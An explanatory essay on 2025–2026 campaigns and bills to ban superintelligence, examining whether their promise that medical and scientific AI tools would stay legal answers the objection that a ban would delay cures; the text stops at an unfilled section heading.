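# The promise of medical and scientific benefits in campaigns to ban superintelligence

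## What the campaigns would ban and what they would leave legal

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that beat the best human specialists at physics, law, programming and military planning. Nobody has built superintelligence, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Since 2025, campaigners in the United States and Britain have asked governments to ban its development. They usually add that AI for medicine and science would stay legal.

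People who want superintelligence often say that it would cure all diseases and reverse ageing, as Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argues against building it. A ban is therefore open to the objection that it would cause deaths by delaying medical progress. The campaigners answer that the cures do not depend on superintelligence.

### The vocabulary

Narrow AI works in only one domain. A chess program is narrow even when no human can beat it. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, including scientific ones. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example.

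Campaigners use "tool AI" to mean AI that does chosen tasks under human control, and they offer it as the alternative to autonomous general systems. One example is a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist. Aguirre wants to prevent any one system from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system can lack one of these and still be very powerful. A general-purpose model under close human supervision could therefore pass as a tool on his test, even though it isn't narrow. So a campaigner who promises to spare "tools" may be promising to leave much more AI legal than one who promises to spare "specialised AI".

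AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Campaigners cite it as a major scientific advance that did not require superintelligence, since the system works in only one domain.

A carve-out is an activity that a ban leaves legal. Lawmakers can create one by writing an express exemption, such as one for vaccine research, or by defining what is banned so that the activity falls outside it. The American bill of 2026 takes the second approach. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A laboratory that trained a model with fewer operations would not breach the pause, whatever the model was for.

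### From an essay to two bills

Aguirre is co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. His March 2025 essay is the fullest statement of the tool AI proposal. He asks governments to measure the computing power used to train and run AI systems and to set hard caps on both uses. Developers of systems that combine all three properties he considers dangerous would be strictly liable for harm, without proof of fault, while developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability. Regulation would be tiered by risk. The safe harbours most resemble a carve-out, whereas the caps would apply whatever the computing is for. Aguirre would leave the decision on more powerful and independent systems until humanity has the science and institutions to build them safely.

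On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute opened a one-sentence petition to the wider public. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or what level of public support would count as strong. A petition can reasonably omit these details, but a legislator would have to supply both.

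Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

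The signatories are a broad group and do not agree on what they signed. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of what it would take to advance towards superintelligence safely, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in the same release, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". A temporary prohibition would delay any cures superintelligence might bring, while a permanent one would prevent them unless tools could supply them.

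ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has concentrated on legislators. By May 2026, more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed its *Campaign Statement*. The statement contrasts specialised AI, "such as those advancing science and medicine", with superintelligent systems that would endanger national security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is milder than a ban, so some signatories may not want a prohibition.

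ControlAI also had lawyers help it draft a bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI's statement, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives ordinary MPs up to ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They did ask for a ban, and they also want Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

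The government declined to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower action on risks to national security. The Commons set the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. Without government support, the bill has little chance of becoming law. Few private members' bills do, because they compete for scarce parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

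In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Unlike the prohibition in the Statement, the bill's ban would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to release an advanced system. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

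Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Not every organisation worried about superintelligence backed the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

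The Senate bill, S. 5493, will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it. By November Casar was already talking about the next one. He wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and thought some Republicans might vote for it.

### What counts as superintelligence

The campaigns use "superintelligence" to mean several different things. The Future of Life Institute's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The definition on the Statement's own page is stricter, requiring AI to outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

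ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can do serious damage to national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so it might cover a system that is no better than people at most things and might exclude a highly intelligent one that lacks these abilities.

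*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence. A system qualifies if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It also qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This second test is looser than the institute's definition, because a system only has to match humans, and only across a broad range of tasks rather than most of them. How much the test covers depends on which humans the drafters had in mind. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems had already matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks, and the systems have improved a great deal since. The ban may therefore cover products now on sale if the comparison is with a typical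 person, but it covers much less if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field.

A program that only predicts protein structures meets none of these definitions. A general-purpose model that a biologist uses both to search the literature and to plan experiments is harder to classify.

Both bills also restrict precursors to superintelligence, which are capabilities, resources or research aims that could lead to it. One example is skill at breaking into computer systems. A medical project whose model fell well short of the definition of superintelligence could still be subject to these rules if the model had acquired a listed capability.

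### A promise and an exemption

When Sobel introduced the British bill, he told the Commons that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligent AI was different. Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". These remarks have no legal force, and the summary that Sanders and Casar published contains no exemption for medicine. The Statement on Superintelligence is a petition, so it could not exempt anything.

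Casar is still right that the pause would leave many systems alone, because it applies only above a threshold of computing power. But that protection depends on a definition, which can change. The British draft, for example, would let ministers add new precursors by regulation, with Parliament's approval. An express exemption would protect a hospital better, because the hospital's lawyer could cite it and a prosecutor would have to respect it. A sponsor's assurance offers much less protection. Judges in both countries may consult such remarks when the wording of a law is unclear, but they cannot add an exemption that the legislature left out. Sponsors also do not control the final text and will not enforce it.

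Campaigners still have reasons to prefer the promise to an express exemption for medical research. An exemption could become a loophole, because a company could describe the training of almost any large model as medical research. But the promise leaves the boundary between banned and legal AI vague, and critics have begun to challenge it. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen noted that one precursor in the American bill is the capacity to automate AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with that capacity. Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now.

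Schlangen's complaint is about AI in general, but it easily extends to medicine. Once campaigners agree that some AI is too valuable to lose, they have to say which AI that is, and an opponent can look for the useful system closest to the line between banned and legal AI. It is unclear whether the promise of medical and scientific benefits answers the objection that a ban would block cures or gives opponents a boundary to attack.

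## The objection that a ban would block cures, and the campaigns' answers

About 170,000 people die every day. The objection is that a government that banned superintelligence would share responsibility for any of those deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. Some of those who have argued this most carefully also think that superintelligence could kill everyone.

### From Andreessen to Bostrom

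Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes the objection most bluntly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". He gives no figures and doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI. The causes of death he expects AI to fix include car crashes and friendly fire in war, and neither obviously requires superintelligence. A ban that left other AI alone could therefore give him much of what he wants, but it would frustrate his larger hope for an "intelligence takeoff" that expands human abilities far beyond their present limits.

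In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains in more detail where the cures would come from. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on a task alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

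Amodei thinks that intelligence isn't enough by itself, because cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, human trials often take years, and good data are scarce. But he argues that a handful of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology. Roughly one arrives each year, often a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and he guesses that these account for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, enough clever researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make them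 at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei expects clinical trials to slow AI-driven medical progress less than people suppose. Trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. He thinks the results could include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan.

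Amodei admits that these are guesses, and his company would profit if they came true. But his essay also contains a direct challenge to anyone who offers tools as a substitute for superintelligence. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, gives instructions to human staff and invents new methods, and he says people often misunderstand him to mean AI that helps scientists analyse their data. Campaigners cite AlphaFold in support of tools, but Amodei treats it as a proof of principle for what much more general AI would do, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". His virtual biologist would have the autonomy, breadth and intelligence that Aguirre does not want any one system to combine.

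None of this makes Amodei an opponent of regulation. He told the interviewer John Collison, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. In September 2026 he was still writing that AI could "cure most major diseases". That same week he and other AI executives called for regulation of their industry, according to Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*

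Amodei estimates how quickly the cures might come, but he does not calculate how much danger people should accept to get them, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does. Bostrom's recent work surprised some of his readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers widely known. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so later.

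His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average if it is never launched. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give a life expectancy of 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

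The threshold is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which would still be a very high risk for a government to take.

In Bostrom's second model, governments can also wait while safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people go on dying of ordinary causes until the launch. Roughly, another year's wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than a person's chance of dying in that year. The best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, and when the initial risk is low it is often best not to wait at all. The best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because very fast progress soon ends the wait and very slow progress leaves little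 reason to wait. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Bostrom assumes that everyone faces the same constant risk of death before superintelligence, which may bias his model toward too short a delay. For someone with 40 years left on average, a constant risk would be 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%. But only about 0.7% of the world's people die each year, because most people are not old. A model that used 2.5% would greatly overstate how many people die during a short delay.

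Bostrom advises moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. A ban on development would do nearly the reverse, since it would stop the work before the system existed. But Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that this was the correct stance. In his foreword to the version posted there, he warns that a decision about timing would have to take other important factors into account.

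### What a ten-year ban might cost

A simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows what the medical assurance contributes. Let *d* be the length of the ban in years, *S* the number of lives that superintelligence would save each year, and *T* the number that permitted tools would save each year. Then:

Lives lost = *d* × (*S* − *T*)

Nobody knows *S* or *T*, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 60 million people die each year, which is close to the real figure, that superintelligence would prevent a fifth of those deaths, or 12 million, and that the ban lasts ten years.

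| Lives saved each year by permitted tools (*T*) | Lives lost over ten years | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 million | about 1.5 percentage points |
| 3 million | 90 million | about 1.1 percentage points |
| 9 million | 30 million | about 0.4 percentage points |

The last column compares the loss with the 8.2 billion people now alive. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, so a ban that leads to 120 million deaths has to cut the risk by about 1.5 points to save as many lives as it loses.

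Honigsbaum notes that experts' estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from 1% to 50%. Someone who puts it at 10% and thinks a ban would remove most of that risk does not need the medical assurance, because for them the ban is worthwhile even if tools save nobody. The assurance can change the answer for people who think the danger is real but small. If a ban removed a 1% risk, and so saved 82 million lives on average, it would pass the test if tools saved 9 million people a year but not if they saved 3 million.

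The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a long delay for even a tiny reduction in the risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this when AI is the cause of extinction, arguing that AI systems that replaced humanity could still spread intelligence across the universe, so the catastrophe would fall only on the eight billion people now alive. This argument will not persuade people who want the future to contain humans.

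The calculation also counts all lives equally, however many years each person would gain. If each of the 120 million people in the first row would have gained ten years, they would lose 1.2 billion years of life under the ban. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion in all. The ban would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 points, instead of 1.5. Bostrom could reply that superintelligence might give those people centuries, but extinction would then take centuries from everyone else too, and the threshold would return to roughly 1.5 points.

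Finally, the calculation favours the objection by assuming that superintelligence would arrive immediately without the ban. If companies needed eight more years to build it, a ten-year ban would delay it by only two, and the loss in the first row would fall from 120 million lives to 24 million. After it arrived, researchers would need time to develop and test the cures, and hospitals would need to get them to patients. Many people already die of diseases that doctors know how to cure, so *S* depends on both discovery and access to treatment.

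However, the delay could easily exceed ten years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the proposal with five others, argued that this would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises. A temporary ban has to bring some benefit of that kind, because otherwise it only postpones the risk. Under a permanent ban like the American bill's, the loss to people now alive would keep growing until the last of them had died, and Bostrom's choice between superintelligence now and never would be the better model.

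### The exception Yudkowsky was willing to drop

The idea of sparing medical AI predates 2025. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that there could be no exceptions, even for governments or armed forces, but added that if he had complete freedom to write the law, he might exempt AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban even slightly.

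When Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, Fortune (2023) accused him of attacking a straw man and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky had come close to calling for that. His proposed moratorium would have stopped large training runs for general-purpose models, including any that scientists wanted for medical research, and he was willing to drop even a narrow exception for biology.

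His willingness to drop the exception makes sense given his view of the risk. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, a ban saves billions of lives, which outweighs the lives that medical tools might save. He could therefore treat the exception as a matter of legal drafting. A campaigner who has to win over people who put the risk at 1% cannot treat it that way.

Yudkowsky's exception was also much narrower than the assurances campaigners give today. He would have restricted what the system learned and how capable it became, whereas they usually talk about what people will use it for. A general-purpose model that helps an oncologist choose a treatment would fail every one of his conditions, because it has learned from internet text and can talk and plan.

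The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, returned to the idea two years later. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how an extremely careful international project might try to build a medical AI. A weak AI would first translate the facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language, to remove information about the papers' human authors and the wider world. The project would then train a second AI on those facts alone, and abandon the effort at the first sign of danger. MIRI thinks the project might produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before it had to stop.

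Even so, MIRI advises against the attempt: "We would prefer not to try at all." It argues that some medical problems require general intelligence, so an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually become more intelligent in general and start to infer things about the world that its developers had left out. MIRI would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and admits that governments have no good reason to trust its choice.

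MIRI's reasoning is a problem for campaigners who promise that medical AI will stay legal. MIRI also wants a halt, but it does not believe developers can keep improving medical AI indefinitely without making it dangerous. If MIRI is right, a safe law would have to limit medical AI too, which would put a ceiling on *T*.

### Permission, sufficiency and diversion

Other campaigners have kept the medical assurance, often near the start of their case. They answer the blocked-cures objection in three ways, sometimes in the same paragraph. The first answer, permission, is that medical AI would stay legal, so a ban would still allow some cures. The second, sufficiency, is that AI tools would deliver most of the cures that superintelligence would. The third, diversion, is that the race to superintelligence draws effort away from useful tools, so those tools would deliver more cures if governments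 stopped the race.

Permission is the most modest of these answers. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence is one example. It grants that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, then turns to the companies that also want to build superintelligence. It does not say whether tools could match what superintelligence would achieve. ControlAI's statement, which contrasts specialised AI with superintelligent AI, is another example. Aguirre gives the same kind of answer in the Future of Life Institute's press release, where he said that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but the companies are racing towards something else.

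A reader can check a claim that a ban would permit a system against the text of a bill, although the announcement of the American bill made no medical promise to check. The answer's weakness is that a system can be legal and still achieve little. Someone who accepts Amodei's account of biology can agree that AlphaFold would remain legal under a ban and still believe that the ban would postpone most of a century's medical progress.

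Several signatories answer this objection directly by arguing that people can get AI's benefits without superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry said in the release, which Hardin wrote, that there is "simply no need" for superintelligence if people want to get the most from AI. Harari argued that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called for the rapid development of tools that help to cure diseases, but he called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", a phrase Harari also used.

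Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had been making the same claim for at least a year. The institute's late-2024 newsletter, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, quotes him calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) unnecessary. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He wanted governments and companies to build tools that would offer the specific benefits of advanced AI without the risk of catastrophe.

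Yoshua Bengio was more guarded in the same release, saying that frontier systems could soon surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks and that these advances "could unlock solutions to major global challenges". He therefore credits some of the benefits to the kind of progress that the other signatories call unnecessary.

Aguirre makes the fullest case that tools are enough in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything" people want from AI. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that medicine already has biologists and chemists who would use better tools to great effect. In his view, nobody needs "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", a phrase that sounds like a reply to Amodei.

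Amodei and Aguirre disagree about whether there are enough good researchers. Amodei thinks biology would advance about ten times as fast with many more talented people working on it, while Aguirre thinks the world has millions of capable people who lack the right tools. If Amodei is right, giving the same scientists better tools will still leave much of the potential progress unrealized.

Critics can also argue that *S* − *T* is smaller because superintelligence would save fewer lives than its advocates expect. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the technology industry, makes this argument. The argument helps the campaigns only up to a point, because if slow trials and scarce data limit what superintelligence can do for patients, they will also limit what tools can do.

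"Yes, it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases," Aguirre writes, and he calls this "a real cost". None of the signatories quoted in the press release mentions it. Aguirre thinks the delay is worth accepting. He argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, but that a rush could end in disaster for everybody.

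Aguirre's "almost everyone" is fair for a short wait. At 60 million deaths a year, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, equal to roughly 7% of the current world population. But Andreessen and Bostrom object on behalf of those people. The phrase would also be untrue if the wait lasted several decades, and Aguirre sets no limit on how long it might take to make superintelligence safe.

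The diversion argument is that the race to superintelligence is holding back useful AI. In the press release, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that people want "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases", but that the big technology companies also want AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". The institute says that tools could bring about a renaissance in AI that helps people flourish, but that companies are pursuing potentially dangerous technology instead.

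In December 2025, Alex Sobel, who later introduced the British bill, wrote *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* for LabourList's Labour Party audience. He listed medical advances among the benefits that the government expects from AI, alongside growth, better public services and cheap energy. He argued that an international ban on superintelligence would "redirect the productive energy of the tech sector" towards more valuable work, and that a British law aimed only at the most powerful systems could let specialised and tool-like AI thrive.

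Aguirre similarly writes that caps on computing power should lead companies to improve smaller and more specialised systems instead of building bigger ones. The institute was still drawing the contrast between tools and replacements in May 2026, in a podcast interview with him entitled *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

It is hard to know whether a ban would shift investment from large general-purpose models to medical software. Investors have paid for these models because they hope to profit from automating many kinds of work, and if a ban ended that hope, they might put their money into something else. Aguirre's partial solution is for the American government to invest in AI for science through the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Public spending would make the shift more credible because it would not depend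 on investors' choices, but a government could fund such a programme without a ban.

Some campaign texts do not depend on these answers. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued in Time in September 2026 that governments should not wait for another warning shot. His headline, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, appeals to danger and urgency, and a reader who finds that convincing has already accepted a reason to give up some cures.

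### Which audience each answer suits

The answer that a ban would still permit medical AI probably suits legislators best. An MP who supports a ban will face questions from hospitals and drug companies in the constituency, and a company that uses AI to analyse scans will want to know whether the ban could cause it legal trouble. The MP can respond to both without estimating how many diseases superintelligence would cure.

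Patients and their families have more reason to ask whether the tools a ban permits would be enough, since a legal tool that finds no treatment is of no use to them. Answering yes to a dying person is risky, because the campaigner has to predict that these tools will produce most of the cures that superintelligence would, before anyone has built either.

Some patients may respond better to candour about the possibility of delayed treatments. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has a high risk of cancer, published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026. She argued that a lack of intelligence is only one of many obstacles to curing cancer, and that researchers have yet to make full use of systems such as AlphaFold. But she accepted that slower AI might delay treatments she could need herself, and preferred that to the present pace. She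 cannot speak for others, however, and someone who is already ill might well choose differently.

The diversion argument is likely to appeal to people who distrust technology companies, or who want growth from AI but dislike the kind of AI on offer, and Sobel was writing for such readers. The argument also lets a campaigner present the ban as a way to get better medicine sooner, which is more attractive than asking people to accept a loss. It would be less persuasive to a scientist whose laboratory relies on a general-purpose model from one of the companies racing to build superintelligence.

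A campaigner who uses the permission and sufficiency arguments together must be careful about which tools the law would permit. Yudkowsky's biological exception would allow so little that it could hardly support a promise of most of the cures. Aguirre can be more hopeful because he would allow much more, including highly intelligent general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, and general systems that perform at a human level but no higher. The American bill would also ban systems that only match broad human performance, so it might forbid some of the tools his optimism depends on.

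## Whether limited AI tools could deliver the medical gains

Whether limited AI tools would be enough depends on what is holding medicine back. If the main constraint is intelligence, a system that outperforms every human scientist should produce far more cures than software that helps those scientists. If the main constraint is something else, such as a lack of good data or patients for trials, superintelligence might not get much further than tools would.

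### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has conducted clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, argues in detail that the shortage lies elsewhere. She isn't neutral, because she directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. She also has a personal reason to care about the answer. Javorsky (2026) writes in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that the published five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was 20% when doctors diagnosed her father with it, and 21.9% fourteen years later.

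For any hard problem, Javorsky asks whether a lack of intelligence is what blocks progress and, if so, whether present AI can already help. For parts of cancer research, she answers yes to both. Chemists have large libraries of compounds known to be safe or harmful in people, so a model trained on them can estimate whether a new compound will be toxic. Other models design molecules, find tumours in mammograms, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. She told the Center for Humane Technology that start-ups and universities build such tools from carefully chosen data and that this progress does not come from ChatGPT, although general-purpose models have recently begun to do some biology.

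Her other obstacles are harder for any AI to remove. One is biology. Mathematics and physics have known rules, and she accepts that AI can greatly accelerate both, but nobody has such rules for the human body. In Javorsky's summary of the essay, simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even if computer chips covered the Earth. But that calculation rules out only this kind of simulation. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a superintelligent system might find similar shortcuts elsewhere.

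Such a shortcut needs data to learn from, and medical data are poor. American hospitals designed their electronic records for billing. Javorsky cites an estimate that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI trained on the published literature would learn its errors too. The United States has no national dataset that links the genetics of cancers with scans and other clinical records. Current AI does well where someone has paid for careful measurement. Javorsky's example is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. Researchers now use its data to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease a decade early.

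Then researchers have to test treatments in people. More than 90% of those that work in mice fail in humans, and most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. The Covid vaccines, which defenders of rapid progress often cite, were faster partly because Covid symptoms appear within days of infection and because the makers could build on more than a decade of earlier work. AI can help find suitable patients and analyse results, but it cannot make a slow disease progress faster.

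A treatment that works may still not reach patients. Scientists used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve, and patients take them only briefly, so a company can't expect to recover the cost of trials. Cost also limits access to CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack a cancer. It can cost more than $400,000 because manufacturers make each dose for one patient. Javorsky hopes that AI will improve manufacturing, and that versions made from donors' cells could lower the price to between $10,000 and $20,000.

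Javorsky overstates how little medicine has progressed. She describes cancer mortality and American drug approvals as largely flat, but the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves roughly twice as many new drugs a year as it did in the 2000s. These gains came without superintelligence, which helps the campaigns, but they also make it harder to argue that more knowledge brings no more cures. Her evidence for that argument is an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 73 days by 2020, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s. But Amodei's forecast is about the ability to use findings, which the growth in their number doesn't measure.

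Javorsky also lists an obstacle that a much better scientist might remove, the lack of biological signals that show early whether a treatment is working. In the essay's closing chapter, *The Roadmap Forward* (2026), she calls finding them the most valuable technical problem in medicine. With such signals, trials could take years instead of a decade. Amodei expects powerful AI to provide better measurement, but Javorsky thinks researchers would still have to wait for at least one full cycle of the disease in patients to validate a signal. Both could be right, since superintelligence might find the signal sooner and every later trial would benefit, even if the first validation is slow.

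### Agents that could do any job

Someone could accept most of Javorsky's obstacles and still conclude that general-purpose agents would do more for medicine than limited tools. Medical progress depends on whole industries. A government that poured money into medical research in 1925 would still not have got MRI scanners, because the usual design needs superconducting magnets and an industry that can supply liquid helium to cool them. New treatments likewise need instruments, factories, trial staff, distributors and people trained to deliver them. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but does none of that work, so agents that could replace skilled workers in all of those jobs might do far more for health.

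On this view, even very good medical AI would not cure cancer or reverse ageing by itself. This is a serious problem for the claim that limited tools are enough, because each obstacle Javorsky finds outside the laboratory strengthens the case for general agents. The view also leaves little room for compromise. People fear these agents because they could do almost any job without human help, but that ability is also what would make them useful, so a law that removed the danger would remove much of the benefit.

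Some of Javorsky's own hopes depend on fairly general AI. She told the Center for Humane Technology that administrative waste may account for 30% to 40% of American health spending, and that AI could do the administrative work so the money went to patients. That work includes reading letters, checking claims and arguing with insurers. It has little in common with predicting protein structures, and software that did it for a whole country would replace a great many office workers.

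General agents would still face physical limits, and Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes several. Measuring the contents of a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says robots still struggle with laboratory work because it involves constant small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence could make robotic laboratories more realistic, but only after someone solves the hard problem of giving robots physical skill. Even then, a study of primate lifespans would take as long as the primates live.

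Amodei worries that regulators will be too slow. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Transformer quotes, he predicts that AI will bring many more new drugs, and better ones. He asks governments to reform drug regulation, which only a legislature or a regulator can do, so that strong candidates can move quickly. He has conceded that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

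His disagreement with Javorsky is therefore narrower than it looks. Both want faster trials and better early signals of success, but they disagree about how much of the delay in medicine very capable AI could remove. Such AI could plausibly choose better targets, design better molecules, find patients sooner and reduce the paperwork between trials. It couldn't shorten the natural course of a disease or force an insurer to pay for a cure.

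### What AlphaFold has changed so far

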